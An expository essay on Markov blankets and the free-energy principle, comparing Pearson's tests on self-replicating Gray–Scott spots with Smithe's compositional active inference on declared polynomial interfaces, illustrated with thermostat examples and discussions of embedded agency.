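Pearson first measured linear correlation, combining the two fluxes into a single number. In one long run with 96,315 observations of spots, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, and −0.190 after allowing for flux. Across this run and three sets of shorter runs, allowing for flux removed about 38 to 40 per cent of the shared variance, whereas allowing for a blanket should remove all or nearly all of it.

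Correlation can miss nonlinear dependence, so he also estimated conditional mutual information. This is zero exactly when two variables are independent given a third, and Pearson measured it in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Using both fluxes made the result worse:

| What one knows about the boundary | Remaining dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
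| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| The concentrations of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux increased the dependence because flux is a common effect of the two sides, which statisticians call a collider. Diffusion depends on the difference in concentration between inside and outside. If two people choose numbers independently, one number gives no information about the other, but once we know the difference, either number determines the other. The concentration at the boundary is a better candidate for a blanket because the two sides act on each other through it, but knowing it removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

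Pearson then replaced the thin boundary with a band of the surrounding chemicals, and measured the dependence between the inside of the spot and a ring beyond the band. As a control, he did the same with disks of matching size in places with no spot:

| Width of the band (pixels) | Empty patches (nats) | Spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flux only | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
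| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

The negative values are estimation error. A band about one spot radius thick acts as a blanket, at least for these averages, which supports the claim that short-range interactions produce approximate blankets. But empty patches also have such blankets, and theirs are thinner. In this result, the spots differ from empty patches only in that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further.

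Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, with the outside as the hidden state and the flux as the observation. This free energy rose before each division and fell afterwards, as one might expect of an organism working to maintain itself. A much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's shape and the average shape, followed almost the same curve. Both measures depend partly on the spot's size, and the equations of motion contain no beliefs. Calculating a free energy that behaves as expected for a system therefore does not show that the system infers anything.

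Pearson lists several limits on the finding. The internal and external states are averages. Averaging over fixed regions can't create dependence, but the boundaries here depend on the chemicals, which could introduce some. He may also have chosen the wrong boundary variables, since a full record of the concentrations all the way around a spot might separate inside from outside better than two totals do. A second way of defining spots gave the same nonlinear result overall, but the linear correlation was only about a third as large when it included spots that touched. The model has no noise, unlike Friston's, and Pearson tested only one set of parameters. He claims only that a thin blanket at the boundary fails, not that the spots have no blanket.

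He also tested single moments, whereas a blanket may more naturally concern histories. Using histories might produce a blanket around each spot, but other regions would have blankets too. Suppose each cell of a grid exchanges chemicals only with its neighbours and has its own independent noise. Any closed ring two cells thick then satisfies sparse coupling, because only the outer layer responds directly to the outside and only the inner layer to the inside. Given the ring's history, the inside and outside are independent, apart from any dependence in the starting state. This holds whether the ring encloses a spot, half a spot or an empty patch.

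## How does the compositional approach build an agent on a declared interface?

In the compositional approach, the modeller starts by declaring the boundary as a list of signals, so the approach needs no rule for choosing among blankets. The modeller then builds an agent from two machines that fit the list. A generative model predicts how observations respond to actions, and a controller holds a belief about the model's hidden state and chooses the actions. Smithe gave this definition in an appendix to *Structured Active Inference* (2024).

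The compositional approach treats interfaces as the objects of a category. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, in which any two arrows that meet end to end combine into a third. Here, an arrow from one interface to another is a wiring pattern for fitting any system with the first interface into a casing with the second. Fitting a system into a casing, and then that casing into a larger one, must give the same result as combining the two patterns first and fitting the system once.

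### Machines and lenses

The simplest interface is a pair of sets (O, I), one of outputs and one of inputs. A Moore machine on this interface has three parts:

- a set of states, X
- an output map, out: X → O, which gives the output for each state
- an update map, upd: X × I → X, which gives the next state for each state and input

A basic thermostat circuit is a Moore machine with O = {on, off} and I = {low, high}. Its state is the last reading. The output map sends "low" to "on" and "high" to "off", and the update map replaces the old reading with the new one.

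A lens from (O, I) to an outer interface (P, J) is a pair of maps:

forward: O → P

backward: O × J → I

The forward map turns the inner system's outputs into outer ones. The backward map computes the inner system's input from the outer input and the inner system's own output, which allows feedback. Suppose a manufacturer puts the circuit into a heater that gives out 0 or 2 kilowatts and takes in the air temperature in degrees. The forward map sends "off" to 0 and "on" to 2. The backward map could return "low" below 19 degrees when the heater is off, and below 21 when it is on. At 20 degrees the heater then stays on or off as it was, so the lens prevents it from flickering around a single threshold without changing the circuit.

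The new machine has the same states as the old one. In state x its output is forward(out(x)), and when it receives input j it moves to upd(x, backward(out(x), j)). Smithe points out that a Moore machine is a lens from (X, X) to (O, I), so fitting a machine into a casing means composing two lenses.

Two machines side by side, one on (O, I) and one on (O′, I′), also form a machine on (O × O′, I × I′). A further lens can connect them, for example by sending the heater's output to the room and the room's temperature back to the heater. But some machines on a combined interface, such as two circuits that share a memory chip, can't be split into one machine for each part.

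### Interfaces that depend on the output

With a lens interface, the list of possible inputs never changes. This is wrong for an eye, which receives images when it is open and nothing when it is closed. A polynomial interface allows for the difference. If there are four possible images, the eye's interface is

p = y^4 + y

Each term stands for one output, here "open" and "closed", and its exponent counts the inputs the system can receive while it shows that output. The exponent for "closed" is one, for a single input that carries no information. If it were zero, the closed eye could receive no input and could never open again, because a Moore machine changes state only when it receives an input.

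We can count the machines that fit p by substituting the number of states for y. Each state needs an output and a next state for every input that output allows. With two states, there are 2^4 + 2 = 18 choices per state, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 machines. A lens interface with two outputs and four inputs is the polynomial 2y^4, which gives 32 choices per state and 1,024 machines, including 700 that react to images with their eyes shut.

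Wiring works as before, except that the inner output now also determines which inputs the backward map may produce. *Polynomial Life* gives the example of a hedgehog that rolls into a ball, so that signals can no longer reach its belly. Software has such interfaces too, since the replies that make sense depend on the request. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the same polynomials to compare software agents with gene networks, without claiming that the two are physically alike.

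### The model and its controller

Smithe's agent has an interface p and a set of hidden states X. Its generative model is a Moore machine on p, except that the update map gives a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. Its controller is an ordinary Moore machine whose states are the agent's possible beliefs, each a probability distribution over X.

The controller sits on a different interface, written [p, y]. Here y is the trivial interface, with one output and one input, so a system on y exchanges no information with anything. An output on [p, y] is a complete way of wiring p into y, meaning a rule that gives an input to send back for every output the model could produce. The controller's input is the output the model actually produces. Once the modeller connects the controller and the model, no inputs or outputs remain open. The pair can then run by itself,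 which an agent needs in order to look ahead with its model.

For a fixed set of observations O and actions A, the model's interface is Oy^A. The whole agent then comes down to four maps, where D(X) is the set of distributions over X:

| Machine | Map | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | X → O | Gives the observation that each hidden state produces |
| Model | X × A → D(X) | Gives the probabilities of the next hidden state after each action |
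| Controller | D(X) × O → A | Chooses an action from a belief and an observation (the policy) |
| Controller | D(X) × O → D(X) | Revises the belief after an observation (perception) |

Suppose the agent is a thermostat whose thermometer is right 80 per cent of the time. Smithe requires each hidden state to produce a definite observation, because the observation determines which inputs are possible next. The hidden state must therefore include the thermometer's errors, so it becomes a pair consisting of the room's condition and the reading. If the controller initially gives a cold room probability 0.5, its belief is as follows.

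| | Reading low | Reading high |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Room warm | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One step runs like this:

1. Before any reading arrives, the controller outputs a rule. There are four to choose from: always on, always off, on only if the reading is low, and on only if it is high. Suppose that the policy is to heat whenever the room is more likely cold than warm, given the reading. The controller then outputs "on only if low".
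2. The reading is low, so the rule turns the heater on.
3. The low reading rules out the right-hand column. The controller rescales the left-hand one, and the probability of a cold room becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.
4. The controller forecasts the effect of the heater. If one step of heating warms a cold room with probability 0.75, and a warm room stays warm, the probability of a cold room falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 before the next reading.

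Smithe describes the update in step 3 as Bayesian inversion. The same map can also carry out step 4, since the belief and the reading together determine the policy's action.

The definition specifies what each map takes in and gives out, and labels one map the policy and another inference, but it includes no equation that they must satisfy. A controller has all the required parts even if its belief stays at 0.5 whatever the thermometer reads and it never turns the heater on. Smithe expects the policy to minimise expected free energy, but that is a further choice by the modeller.

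### Which side the outputs are on

In the hedgehog example, an output is something the animal does. Smithe uses this convention throughout *Polynomial Life*, where a system acts by changing its configuration and its inputs are the signals that reach it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) likewise model an agent as a Moore machine with actions as outputs and sensor values as inputs. The generative model in the 2024 definition instead has observations as outputs and actions as inputs.

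The two conventions are compatible because the model stands in for the environment, whose outputs are what the agent senses. The controller still outputs actions, or rules for choosing them. Its interface does not depend on whether it is connected to a model or to the real environment, so the controller can use the same connection to plan and to act.

But changing sides affects the eye. The interface y^4 + y describes the eye from the agent's side. Its dual, [y^4 + y, y], is 4y^2, in which the environment offers one of four images and receives "open" or "closed". The generative model belongs on 4y^2, so the controller's interface is the dual of 4y^2, which is 16y^4. A machine on 16y^4 receives one of the four images at every step, even when the eye is closed, so taking the dual twice loses the restriction that y^4 + y was meant to express. A modeller could restore it by adding "dark" as a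 fifth observation and writing the model so that a closed eye always produces it, but the restriction would then be part of the model rather than the interface.

In the 2024 definition, the actions available at an interface can depend on the current observation. For example, someone who sees an open drawer can close it but can't open it. Smithe calls the resulting policies "typed", since only some sequences of actions are valid, and a program could check a policy for invalid steps before anyone runs it.

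### Does an interface generalise a Markov blanket?

In the one remark about Markov blankets in *Polynomial Life*, Smithe calls the blanket "an informal notion" of a system's boundary, and believes that polynomials can make it precise and clear up much of the confusion about it. By 2024 he was claiming that interfaces vastly generalise the Markov blanket of an agent's generative model.

Neither paper proves a theorem connecting interfaces with conditional independence, and earlier examples show that there is no simple one. Each room heated by the radiator fits an interface whose only input is the radiator's temperature, yet the two rooms are still correlated at 0.2 given that temperature, so a system can have the interface without the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues' three-variable example has a blanket, but an interface that lists only the blanket's signals would omit the direct influence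 between internal and external states.

The claim makes more sense if "blanket" means an agent's fixed set of observations and actions, a looser usage common among people who build active inference models. That is the special case Oy^A, and polynomial interfaces go beyond it. Smithe seems to have this meaning in mind when he complains that current models suit agents with "unchanging Markov blankets". The closest statistical counterpart of an interface is the path-wise blanket, which also follows from a limit on the signals that can pass, if the noise is independent.

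### What the modeller declares and what follows

| The modeller declares | What follows |
|---|---|
| Interfaces, and the wiring between them | The machine that results from connecting the parts |
| A model of each part, with a prior | The exact posterior for the whole, from the posteriors of the parts |
| A way of approximating the posteriors | The free energy of the whole, and equations of motion that reduce it |
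| Habits and preferences | A probability for each plan |

*Polynomial Life* encodes a system's goals in its prior. A system that has to keep its blood pH within bounds gets a prior concentrated on the acceptable range. Because the prior is so confident, the easiest way to reduce free energy is to move somewhere with the right pH rather than revise the belief. Smithe warns against a prior with no uncertainty, since a system with one would never update its belief and would act regardless of its real surroundings. He also sketches how cells arrange themselves into a pattern, with each cell given a prior for the chemical signals it should receive from its neighbours. For an organism that maintains itself, the prior would have to encode something like "maintain my morphology", and he says the best way to write this down isn't clear.

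Virgo and colleagues say more bluntly that the observer imposes the goal, and that it is not a physical property of the system. Their example is a thermostat, which counts as good if it keeps the room between 19 and 25 degrees.

*Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and Smithe, 2023) derives the standard formula for planning in active inference from a declared model. The modeller supplies three things: a generative model that links plans to present and future observations, a distribution E over plans that represents the agent's habits, and a distribution C over future observations that represents its preferences. The agent then plans by treating its preferences as if they were evidence about the future and inferring which plan probably led there. In the exact answer, the probability of a plan is proportional to the product of its probability under E, the probability of the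 present observation under that plan, and the average value of C over the future observations the plan is expected to lead to.

Tull and colleagues approximate the exact answer to avoid its large sums, and arrive at

plan = softmax(log E − F − G)

Softmax takes exponentials and rescales them to add up to 1. F is the variational free energy of the present observation under each plan. G is the expected free energy, which has two parts: how uncertain a reading would still be if the hidden state were known, and how far the forecast diverges from the preferences.

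Suppose the thermostat has received its low reading, its habits favour neither setting, C assigns probability 0.9 to a high reading, and the room doesn't change with the heater off. F is the same for both settings, because neither can affect a reading that has already arrived.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of a high reading | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Expected free energy, G | 0.682 | 1.473 |
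| Probability of the plan, by the formula | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the plan, by exact updating | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The approximation is reasonable here. The answer also depends heavily on the preferences, C. With this C, the formula gives "on" a probability of 0.53 even after a high reading, because C does not penalize fuel use.

The approximation isn't always so close. Tull and colleagues reach it by treating two inequalities as approximate equalities. Suppose the thermometer is perfect and the agent doesn't mind which reading comes next. One plan makes the next reading certain, and the other leaves it as a coin toss. Exact updating gives each plan a probability of 1/2, but the formula gives the certain plan 1/3 and the uncertain one 2/3. The difference comes from replacing a simpler score with G, which also rewards a plan for the information that the next reading is expected to give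 about the hidden state. Supporters of active inference like this feature because it makes agents explore, but it enters the derivation through an approximation and doesn't follow from the exact update.

### Putting free energies together

To build large agents from small ones, modellers must be able to compute the free energy of the whole from the free energies of the parts. Smithe and Perin (2025) prove a chain rule for this in *AutoBayes*. When one model feeds into another, the total free energy is that of the second model plus the average free energy of the first, averaged over the second model's belief about what passed between them.

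The thermostat's prior and its thermometer are two such parts. After a low reading and the correct update to 0.8, the prior contributes 0.693 and the thermometer contributes 0, so the total is 0.693, the surprisal of a reading with probability 0.5. If the belief stays at 0.5, the thermometer's contribution rises to 0.223 and the total to 0.916.

Tull and colleagues had argued that a system can minimise its total free energy by minimising it within each component. Smithe and Perin's more qualified result shows that the gradients of the parts don't generally combine into the gradient of the whole, because adjusting one part changes the prior it passes forward or the belief it passes back. They expect that software can account for this.

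Inference processes placed in parallel lose the information that their parts carry about each other. Suppose two rooms are always both cold or both warm, each with probability 0.5, and each has its own thermometer that is right 80 per cent of the time. If both thermometers read low, the rooms are cold with probability 0.94. But when a modeller places the two inference processes in parallel, each uses only the prior for its own room and gives a probability of 0.8. Smithe and Perin measure this loss by the mutual information between the parts. Category theory lets the modeller track the loss but not undo it. To get 0.94, the modeller has to build one model that covers both rooms.

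### From a model to equations of motion

The agents so far move in discrete steps and update by exact calculation. To connect them with brains or other physical systems, Smithe uses an "approximate inference doctrine", a recipe for turning each statistical model into a dynamical system that performs inference under that model. Translating a compound model must give the same dynamics as translating its parts and wiring them together.

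His main example is the Laplace doctrine, which assumes that every distribution is a narrow Gaussian and lets the belief move down the slope of free energy. Take a room whose temperature has a prior with mean m and variance v, and a thermometer that gives a reading s with error variance w. Let μ be the centre of the belief. The doctrine produces

dμ/dt = (s − μ)/w − (μ − m)/v

The first term pulls the belief towards the reading and the second pulls it back towards the prior. With m = 20, s = 18 and both variances equal to 1, μ settles at 19, the posterior mean.

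In the compositional approach, the modeller first chooses a belief about the room and then constructs the equation for μ to follow it, so μ encodes that belief by design. The blanket derivation instead goes from an equation for μ to a belief that μ might encode.

Smithe (2022), in *Open dynamical systems as coalgebras for polynomial functors*, extended Moore machines to continuous time and random motion, so that equations like the one above can describe systems with polynomial interfaces. Friston's work begins from stochastic differential equations, so with this extension both programmes can at least describe the same physical systems.

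### Progress since the announcement

Smithe began his 2024 announcement by asking how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle, which he thought active inference had no standard way to do. The rider's possible actions and sensations change, so the interface has to change too. His appendix sketches two devices for such cases. The first is a manager, a system that directs other systems. A manager for a building could take one instruction, pass an action to each of two room thermostats, and combine their predictions into a single prediction for the building. From outside, only the building's interface is visible. The second device is an agent whose actions are changes to the structure or interface of an agent, possibly itself. Smithe says one might imagine such an agent searching for the structure that best explains its observations, but he doesn't work through an example or return to the bicycle.

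The announcement promised that a full paper would "follow soon", but none appears to have been published. In March 2026, the seminar abstract *Categorical systems theory* (Corfield, 2026) still cited the 2024 announcement as a starting point for the idea of agents and controllers with dual interfaces. The managers partly fulfil an older promise in *Compositional Active Inference II* to treat several interacting agents.

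Other parts of the programme have advanced further. *AutoBayes* has complete definitions and a proof of the chain rule, and Smithe and Perin acknowledge that Smithe's earlier definitions of the same building blocks didn't compose as well. But it covers inference but not action, and it leaves the software for later. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) addresses how an agent's generative model has to relate to the process that actually produces its observations. It treats both as machines of the kind described here and uses maps from one to the other to express their relation as a form of consistency. The 2024 definition doesn't require this consistency, so it still counts a thermostat as an agent even if heaters cool rooms in the thermostat's model.

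## Which of the criticisms does a declared interface avoid?

A declared interface avoids most of the mathematical criticisms of the blanket derivation, though the reason varies by criticism. It does not avoid the complaint that the modeller draws the boundary. The interface specifies which parts of a system can influence which others, and makes no claim about which parts are independent in a steady state. Biehl and colleagues said that their objections do not affect any approach that assumes its agent rather than deriving it.

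| Criticism of the blanket derivation | Does it apply to a declared interface? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket | No | The construction never uses independence at a single moment |
| A living thing may have no steady state | No | A machine has an update map whether or not its statistics settle down |
| Restrictions on solenoidal flow weaken or remove the influence of the senses | No | The modeller writes that influence into the update map |
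| The free energy lemma is false | No | The controller's states are beliefs by definition |
| The belief may be badly wrong | Yes | The definition of an agent accepts any update map |
| Inference holds only on average | No | The update map applies to every run |
| Memory breaks the blanket | No | A machine's state can store anything from its past |
| The modeller picks one boundary out of many | Yes | The modeller declares the interface |
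| The boundaries of living things change | Partly | An interface can have several modes, but the modeller has to specify them |

Wrong beliefs are less of a problem for a declared interface than for the blanket derivation, where a belief fixed at 100 could pass the test because it had the same slopes as a correct one. Smithe's definition also admits a belief that never moves, but the modeller has written down both the belief and the generative model, so they can calculate how bad the belief is. If the modeller also adopts the Laplace doctrine, the belief has to move from 100 towards the posterior mean.

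### How close is an interface to a path-wise blanket?

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) derives a path-wise blanket from sparse coupling and independent noise, without assuming a steady state. No one in either programme seems to have published a detailed comparison between this blanket and an interface, but the definitions are enough to work one out.

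The four equations of sparse coupling describe two machines wired to each other. Active and internal states respond only to each other and to the sensory states s, so they form one machine, with state (a, μ), input s and output a. External and sensory states form the other, with state (η, s), input a and output s.

The argument also works in reverse. When Smithe places two random machines side by side, he multiplies their transition probabilities, which makes their noise independent. If their starting states are also independent, the probability of a whole history splits into one factor for each machine, and the history of the signals is a path-wise blanket. Friston and colleagues assume independent noise separately, but Smithe's rule for combining machines includes it. To model a heatwave that affects both rooms, the modeller has to give the weather its own machine, wired to each room, or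 treat both rooms as one machine.

The water tank shows why the exact choice of allowed influences matters. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead let the boundary respond to both the inside and the outside, and say that a path-wise blanket follows because inside and outside don't influence each other directly. The tank fits their equations, yet its air and water have a partial correlation of −0.05 given the history of the glass. Friston and colleagues set a stricter condition, that no equation of motion may depend on both internal and external states. An interface makes the problem easier to see because the water's interface has to list both the temperature it sends to the glass and the temperature it receives from the glass.

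Even where the two coincide, an interface with a machine on it contains more information than a blanket. A path-wise blanket describes only the histories that occur, while a machine has a response to every input on its list. In a room that never gets cold, a working thermostat and one stuck at "off" produce the same readings and switch positions, so their blanket statistics are identical. They are still different machines, because only the working one would respond to a low reading. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that their definition of an object's type, which uses blanket statistics, is specific to an environment.

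The path version also needs further conditions to describe anything as inference. Friston and colleagues require a one-to-one map from histories of the blanket to the most likely internal histories, so that each internal history identifies a posterior. Suppose a circuit receives only the sum of the temperatures in two rooms. A cold first room and a warm second room produce the same internal history as the reverse, but the two cases require different beliefs, so the internal history cannot identify the right one. A modeller who declares interfaces can list the sum as the observation and give the circuit a belief based on that.

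For active states, Friston and colleagues also require that the agent's own history carry no information about the outside beyond what the history of the sensory states provides. This condition excludes a heater whose random switching helps to predict the room's temperature, as does the restriction needed to save the 2013 lemma. An agent built on a declared interface does not have to meet either condition.

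### Who chooses the interface?

The modeller chooses a declared interface, so the complaint that Bruineberg and colleagues made about blankets applies to it in full. Suppose a heated room has four parts in a loop: the air, the thermometer, the circuit and the switch. Any group of these parts can be the agent, as long as at least one part is left to be the environment. That gives 14 possible agents, each with its own interface. One of them consists of the air and the switch, with the thermometer and circuit as its environment. Wiring is useful because the whole comes out the same however one groups the parts, but this also means that composition gives no reason to prefer any of the 14.

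Beck and Ramstead criticise the engineering practice of declaring the limits of a subsystem, which makes them "an arbitrary, user-defined boundary", and their algorithm is meant to replace it. But many supporters of the free-energy principle also declare the boundary, as Smithe does. *On Bayesian Mechanics* restricts the principle to things that someone has defined by a blanket and a partition.

An interface can still be wrong about a physical system, because it implies that the system's state and the listed inputs are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state. For example, the self-replicating chemical spots can be simulated on a grid where each cell exchanges chemicals only with its neighbours. An interface whose only inputs are the total fluxes of the two chemicals into the spot is incomplete, because the spot will develop differently if the same totals enter mostly from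 the left or mostly from the right. A complete interface would list both concentrations at every point just outside the edge, which means more than two hundred numbers for a spot with a radius of 20 cells.

This test rejects an incomplete list of signals, but it doesn't show which region is the agent, because half a spot or an empty patch also has a complete list. Pearson had a related worry in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*. He kept flux as his main blanket variable even after boundary concentration gave a better result, because choosing whichever variable looked best would be the kind of after-the-fact fitting that Raja and colleagues warned about.

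### Does the system implement the model?

The modeller also chooses the generative model, and a system can have the right interface without implementing the agent someone has declared on it. One natural test uses Smithe's maps between machines, which translate each state of one machine into a state of another. The result must be the same whether the update comes before or after the translation. By this test, a physical circuit implements a controller if such a map takes the circuit's states to the controller's beliefs and the circuit and controller give the same outputs.

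The basic thermostat circuit, which stores only the last reading, fails this test for the agent in the last section. That agent's thermometer is right 80 per cent of the time. After a low reading, the agent put the probability of a cold room at 0.8, then lowered it to 0.2 to allow for the heater. If the next reading is also low, the probability rises to 0.5. The circuit is in the same state after both low readings, so that state can't stand for both 0.8 and 0.5. After the second reading, the agent also turns the heater off, because a cold room is no longer more likely than a warm one, while the circuit leaves it on.

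The circuit's states do match the beliefs for a different model. Suppose the room is equally likely to become cold or warm before each reading, whatever happened earlier. The right belief is then always 0.8 after a low reading and 0.2 after a high one, so two states are enough. This model is strange for a thermostat because the heater has no effect, but the circuit's states fit it better than they fit the sensible model. The interface is the same for both models.

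A modeller therefore needs a reason to assign one model rather than another to a physical system. Smithe hopes a canonical choice exists, but this is still a conjecture in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*.

### Growth, division and the exchange of matter

Polynomial interfaces handle eyes that open and close well, because the modeller can list both modes in advance. Living things also change in ways that are harder to list. Pearson measured how far the boundaries of his spots moved between frames 10 time units apart. The median was 3 per cent of the radius and the 99th percentile was 17 per cent, with the largest changes at divisions and before deaths. A fixed boundary would be a fair approximation for most of a spot's life, but not around division and death, the events that make it resemble an organism.

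Growth is the easiest of these changes to describe. Suppose a cell has receptors on its surface, each of which is either free or bound to a signalling molecule. A cell with n receptors can receive 2^n different inputs, so an interface for a cell of any size is

y^2 + y^4 + y^8 + y^16 + …

with one term for each number of receptors. A polynomial can have infinitely many terms, so the modeller needs a rule that generates the modes and doesn't have to write them all out. Death is simple too, because the modeller can represent it with a term of exponent zero, which a machine can never leave.

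Division is harder because one agent becomes two. Two cells with three receptors each can receive 8 × 8 = 64 different inputs, and so can one cell with six receptors. The number of inputs therefore doesn't show how many cells there are. The modeller can add a label for the number of cells, but the cells are separate because the machine's state splits into two parts, each of which responds only to its own inputs, and the interface doesn't specify that split. To follow a cell's descendants on a single interface, the modeller also has to provide for the whole colony before the first cell divides.

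Smithe's agents that change their own structure might help if a division could be one of those changes. But he requires each change to respect the dynamics of the model it starts from, and he doesn't work out whether a division would.

In the Gray–Scott equations, division follows from the reaction and diffusion of two chemicals, so the modeller doesn't have to list it as a possibility. The interface approach can describe a division that the modeller has anticipated, but it can predict one only if the modeller supplies dynamics that produce it.

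The exchange of matter causes no trouble for the interface itself, because a machine's state needn't refer to particular molecules. A flame can be the same machine all the way along a fuse, although it burns new material at each point. The difficulty is in linking the machine to the physical world, since the particles that implement it keep changing. Beck and Ramstead use changing labels to try to keep track of them. Smithe's definitions include nothing similar, and they don't require matter to be conserved, so a modeller could declare a cell that takes in one molecule and releases ten.

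Organisms also produce their own boundaries. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object that writers on the free-energy principle confuse a Markov blanket with the process by which a living system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A declared interface faces at least as strong an objection, because the modeller specifies it before the organism has done anything. *Polynomial Life* suggests that an organism's goal of maintaining its form could be encoded as a prior that makes it avoid a configuration representing dissolution. This might describe how an organism preserves a boundary, but the modeller would already have specified both the boundary and what counts as losing it.

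### Does the agent stand outside its world?

A more general objection to fixed channels comes from research on artificial agents. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials, and can alter herself.

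Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two such agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so neither considers the true environment. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out to formalise such failures and prove that they occur.

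A declared interface gives every agent a controller and a screen, so the objection seems to apply to Smithe's agents as well. He doesn't discuss it, but his constructions suggest a reply. A modeller can wire an agent to its environment, treat the result as one larger system, and place that system inside another. The circuit and the room are both machines, and neither has a special status. The agent is part of the whole system, though the modeller is outside it.

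This answers the objection for the modeller's description, but it doesn't put the agent into its own generative model, which Emmy needs to reason about herself. It also doesn't guarantee that the modeller has listed every channel. A fire in the room affects the thermostat by melting the circuit as well as by raising the reading. If the interface has only the inputs "low" and "high", placing the thermostat inside a model of the whole house won't add the missing channel.

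Another difficulty is the controller's size, because Smithe's definition gives it a state for every possible belief. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 hidden states, and an exact belief about them consists of 1,048,575 independent numbers. The controller is then far larger than the world it models. A model with finitely many hidden states also can't fully represent the controller, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs. For the same reason, two such agents can't have complete finite models of each other.

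Approximate beliefs need much less storage, since a controller that uses the Laplace doctrine can store little more than a mean for each quantity. The agent may then be unable to represent the true world, which Demski and Garrabrant say ruins many theoretical guarantees. This is probably less of a problem for active inference than for AIXI, because active inference is only meant to perform approximate inference.

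Copies of the agent cause a different problem. Suppose two flats have identical thermostats, which always receive the same readings, and share a fuse that blows if both heaters are on. In each thermostat's model, the other heater is on half the time, so turning on its own heater carries a 50 per cent risk of blowing the fuse. In fact the fuse is certain to blow, because the other thermostat makes the same choice. The wiring diagram correctly shows no wire between the two thermostats, but an agent that reasons only about its own output will get the risk wrong. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether such an agent should act as if it controlled both copies, and an interface doesn't settle that question.

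Fixed channels do have one advantage for planning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent has trouble evaluating alternatives if it already knows what it will do. If it is certain not to take an action, that action has probability zero, and conditioning on it to calculate the expected result means dividing zero by zero. Smithe's model avoids this because it specifies what follows each available action, including actions the policy never chooses. The blanket derivation starts from a joint probability density over agent and world, which puts the agent inside its world from the beginning, but the density alone doesn't determine what would follow an action that never occurs.

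Smithe's agents that change their own structure come closest to Emmy. In his sketch, the agent's interface lists every generative model on every interface. But the list can't easily include the agent that uses it. A list of every agent with finitely many states and signals is infinitely long, so an agent with the whole list as its interface is not finite and isn't on the list. A shorter list might include its user, though Smithe doesn't construct one. This limitation hardly matters for a bacterium, which nobody expects to model itself, but it makes the reply from nesting insufficient for an agent that can rewrite its own program.

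## Does declaring the interface give up explaining where agents come from?

Declaring the interface doesn't give up an explanation of where agents come from, because the Markov-blanket derivation doesn't provide one. The derivation starts with a system that someone has already divided into agent and world, then describes what the agent's side appears to do. A modeller who declares an interface does lose a method for finding beliefs in a system's dynamics, but that method works only in restricted cases.

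### Three claims about origins

Friston's 2013 paper makes a bold statement about origins. In its abstract, Friston calls life "an inevitable and emergent property" of any random dynamical system that has a Markov blanket and whose long-run averages converge. The philosopher Kathryn Nave quotes a broader statement from his 2019 monograph in her doctoral thesis, *Every body’s gotta eat* (2022). She describes the principle as an attempt to define what it is to exist. Friston writes that "everything of interest about life and the universe can be derived" from it. Statements like these combine three claims:

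- Short-range forces produce Markov blankets.
- Anything with a Markov blanket looks as if it infers and acts.
- This explains life, or mind.

Short-range forces produce blankets, at least over histories, but producing a blanket is different from producing a thing. When a jar of oil and vinegar is shaken and left to stand, the thoroughly mixed liquids separate into drops. Molecules affect only their near neighbours the whole time, so if the noise is independent from place to place, a path-wise blanket surrounds the place where a drop will form long before the drop exists. The drop forms because water molecules attract each other more strongly than they attract oil, and this explanation doesn't need the blanket.

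Friston's primordial soup comes closer to showing a boundary that forms over time, but he had to set up the conditions. He added a force that pulls every particle towards the centre to keep them close enough to interact. He reports that most parameter values gave settled behaviour after about 1,000 seconds. With others, the soup behaved like a gas, froze into something like a crystal, or had such violent collisions that its averages never converged. The forces, the chemistry and the pull towards the centre explain why the particles gather, and Friston looked for the blanket afterwards.

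His paper covers behaviour over seconds to hours, and he says that a full account of life would have to include evolution, development, DNA and ribosomes. It also leaves out reproduction, though he suggests studying it by making the blankets dissolve and re-form in cycles and testing whether the internal states of one cycle code for a similar system in the next. Most importantly, he says that he has not addressed "the conditions that are necessary for the emergence of ergodic Markov blankets", and leaves them to computational chemistry and theoretical biology.

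### Why the derivation cannot explain its own boundary

The mathematics mainly supports a conditional claim, that things with blankets look like agents. If a system has a Gaussian steady state, a Markov blanket and a synchronisation map, then its expected internal state minimises free energy. The theorem assumes the blanket, so it can't explain why there is one.

Supporters of the principle say this fairly openly. In the encyclopedia entry *The Free Energy Principle*, Ramstead (2024) writes that the principle rests on a "stipulative definition of a thing" in terms of internal states and their boundary. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, Friston defines an observer as something that has a Markov blanket. He then says it is fairly straightforward to show that what happens inside the blanket entails a generative model of what the observer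 senses.

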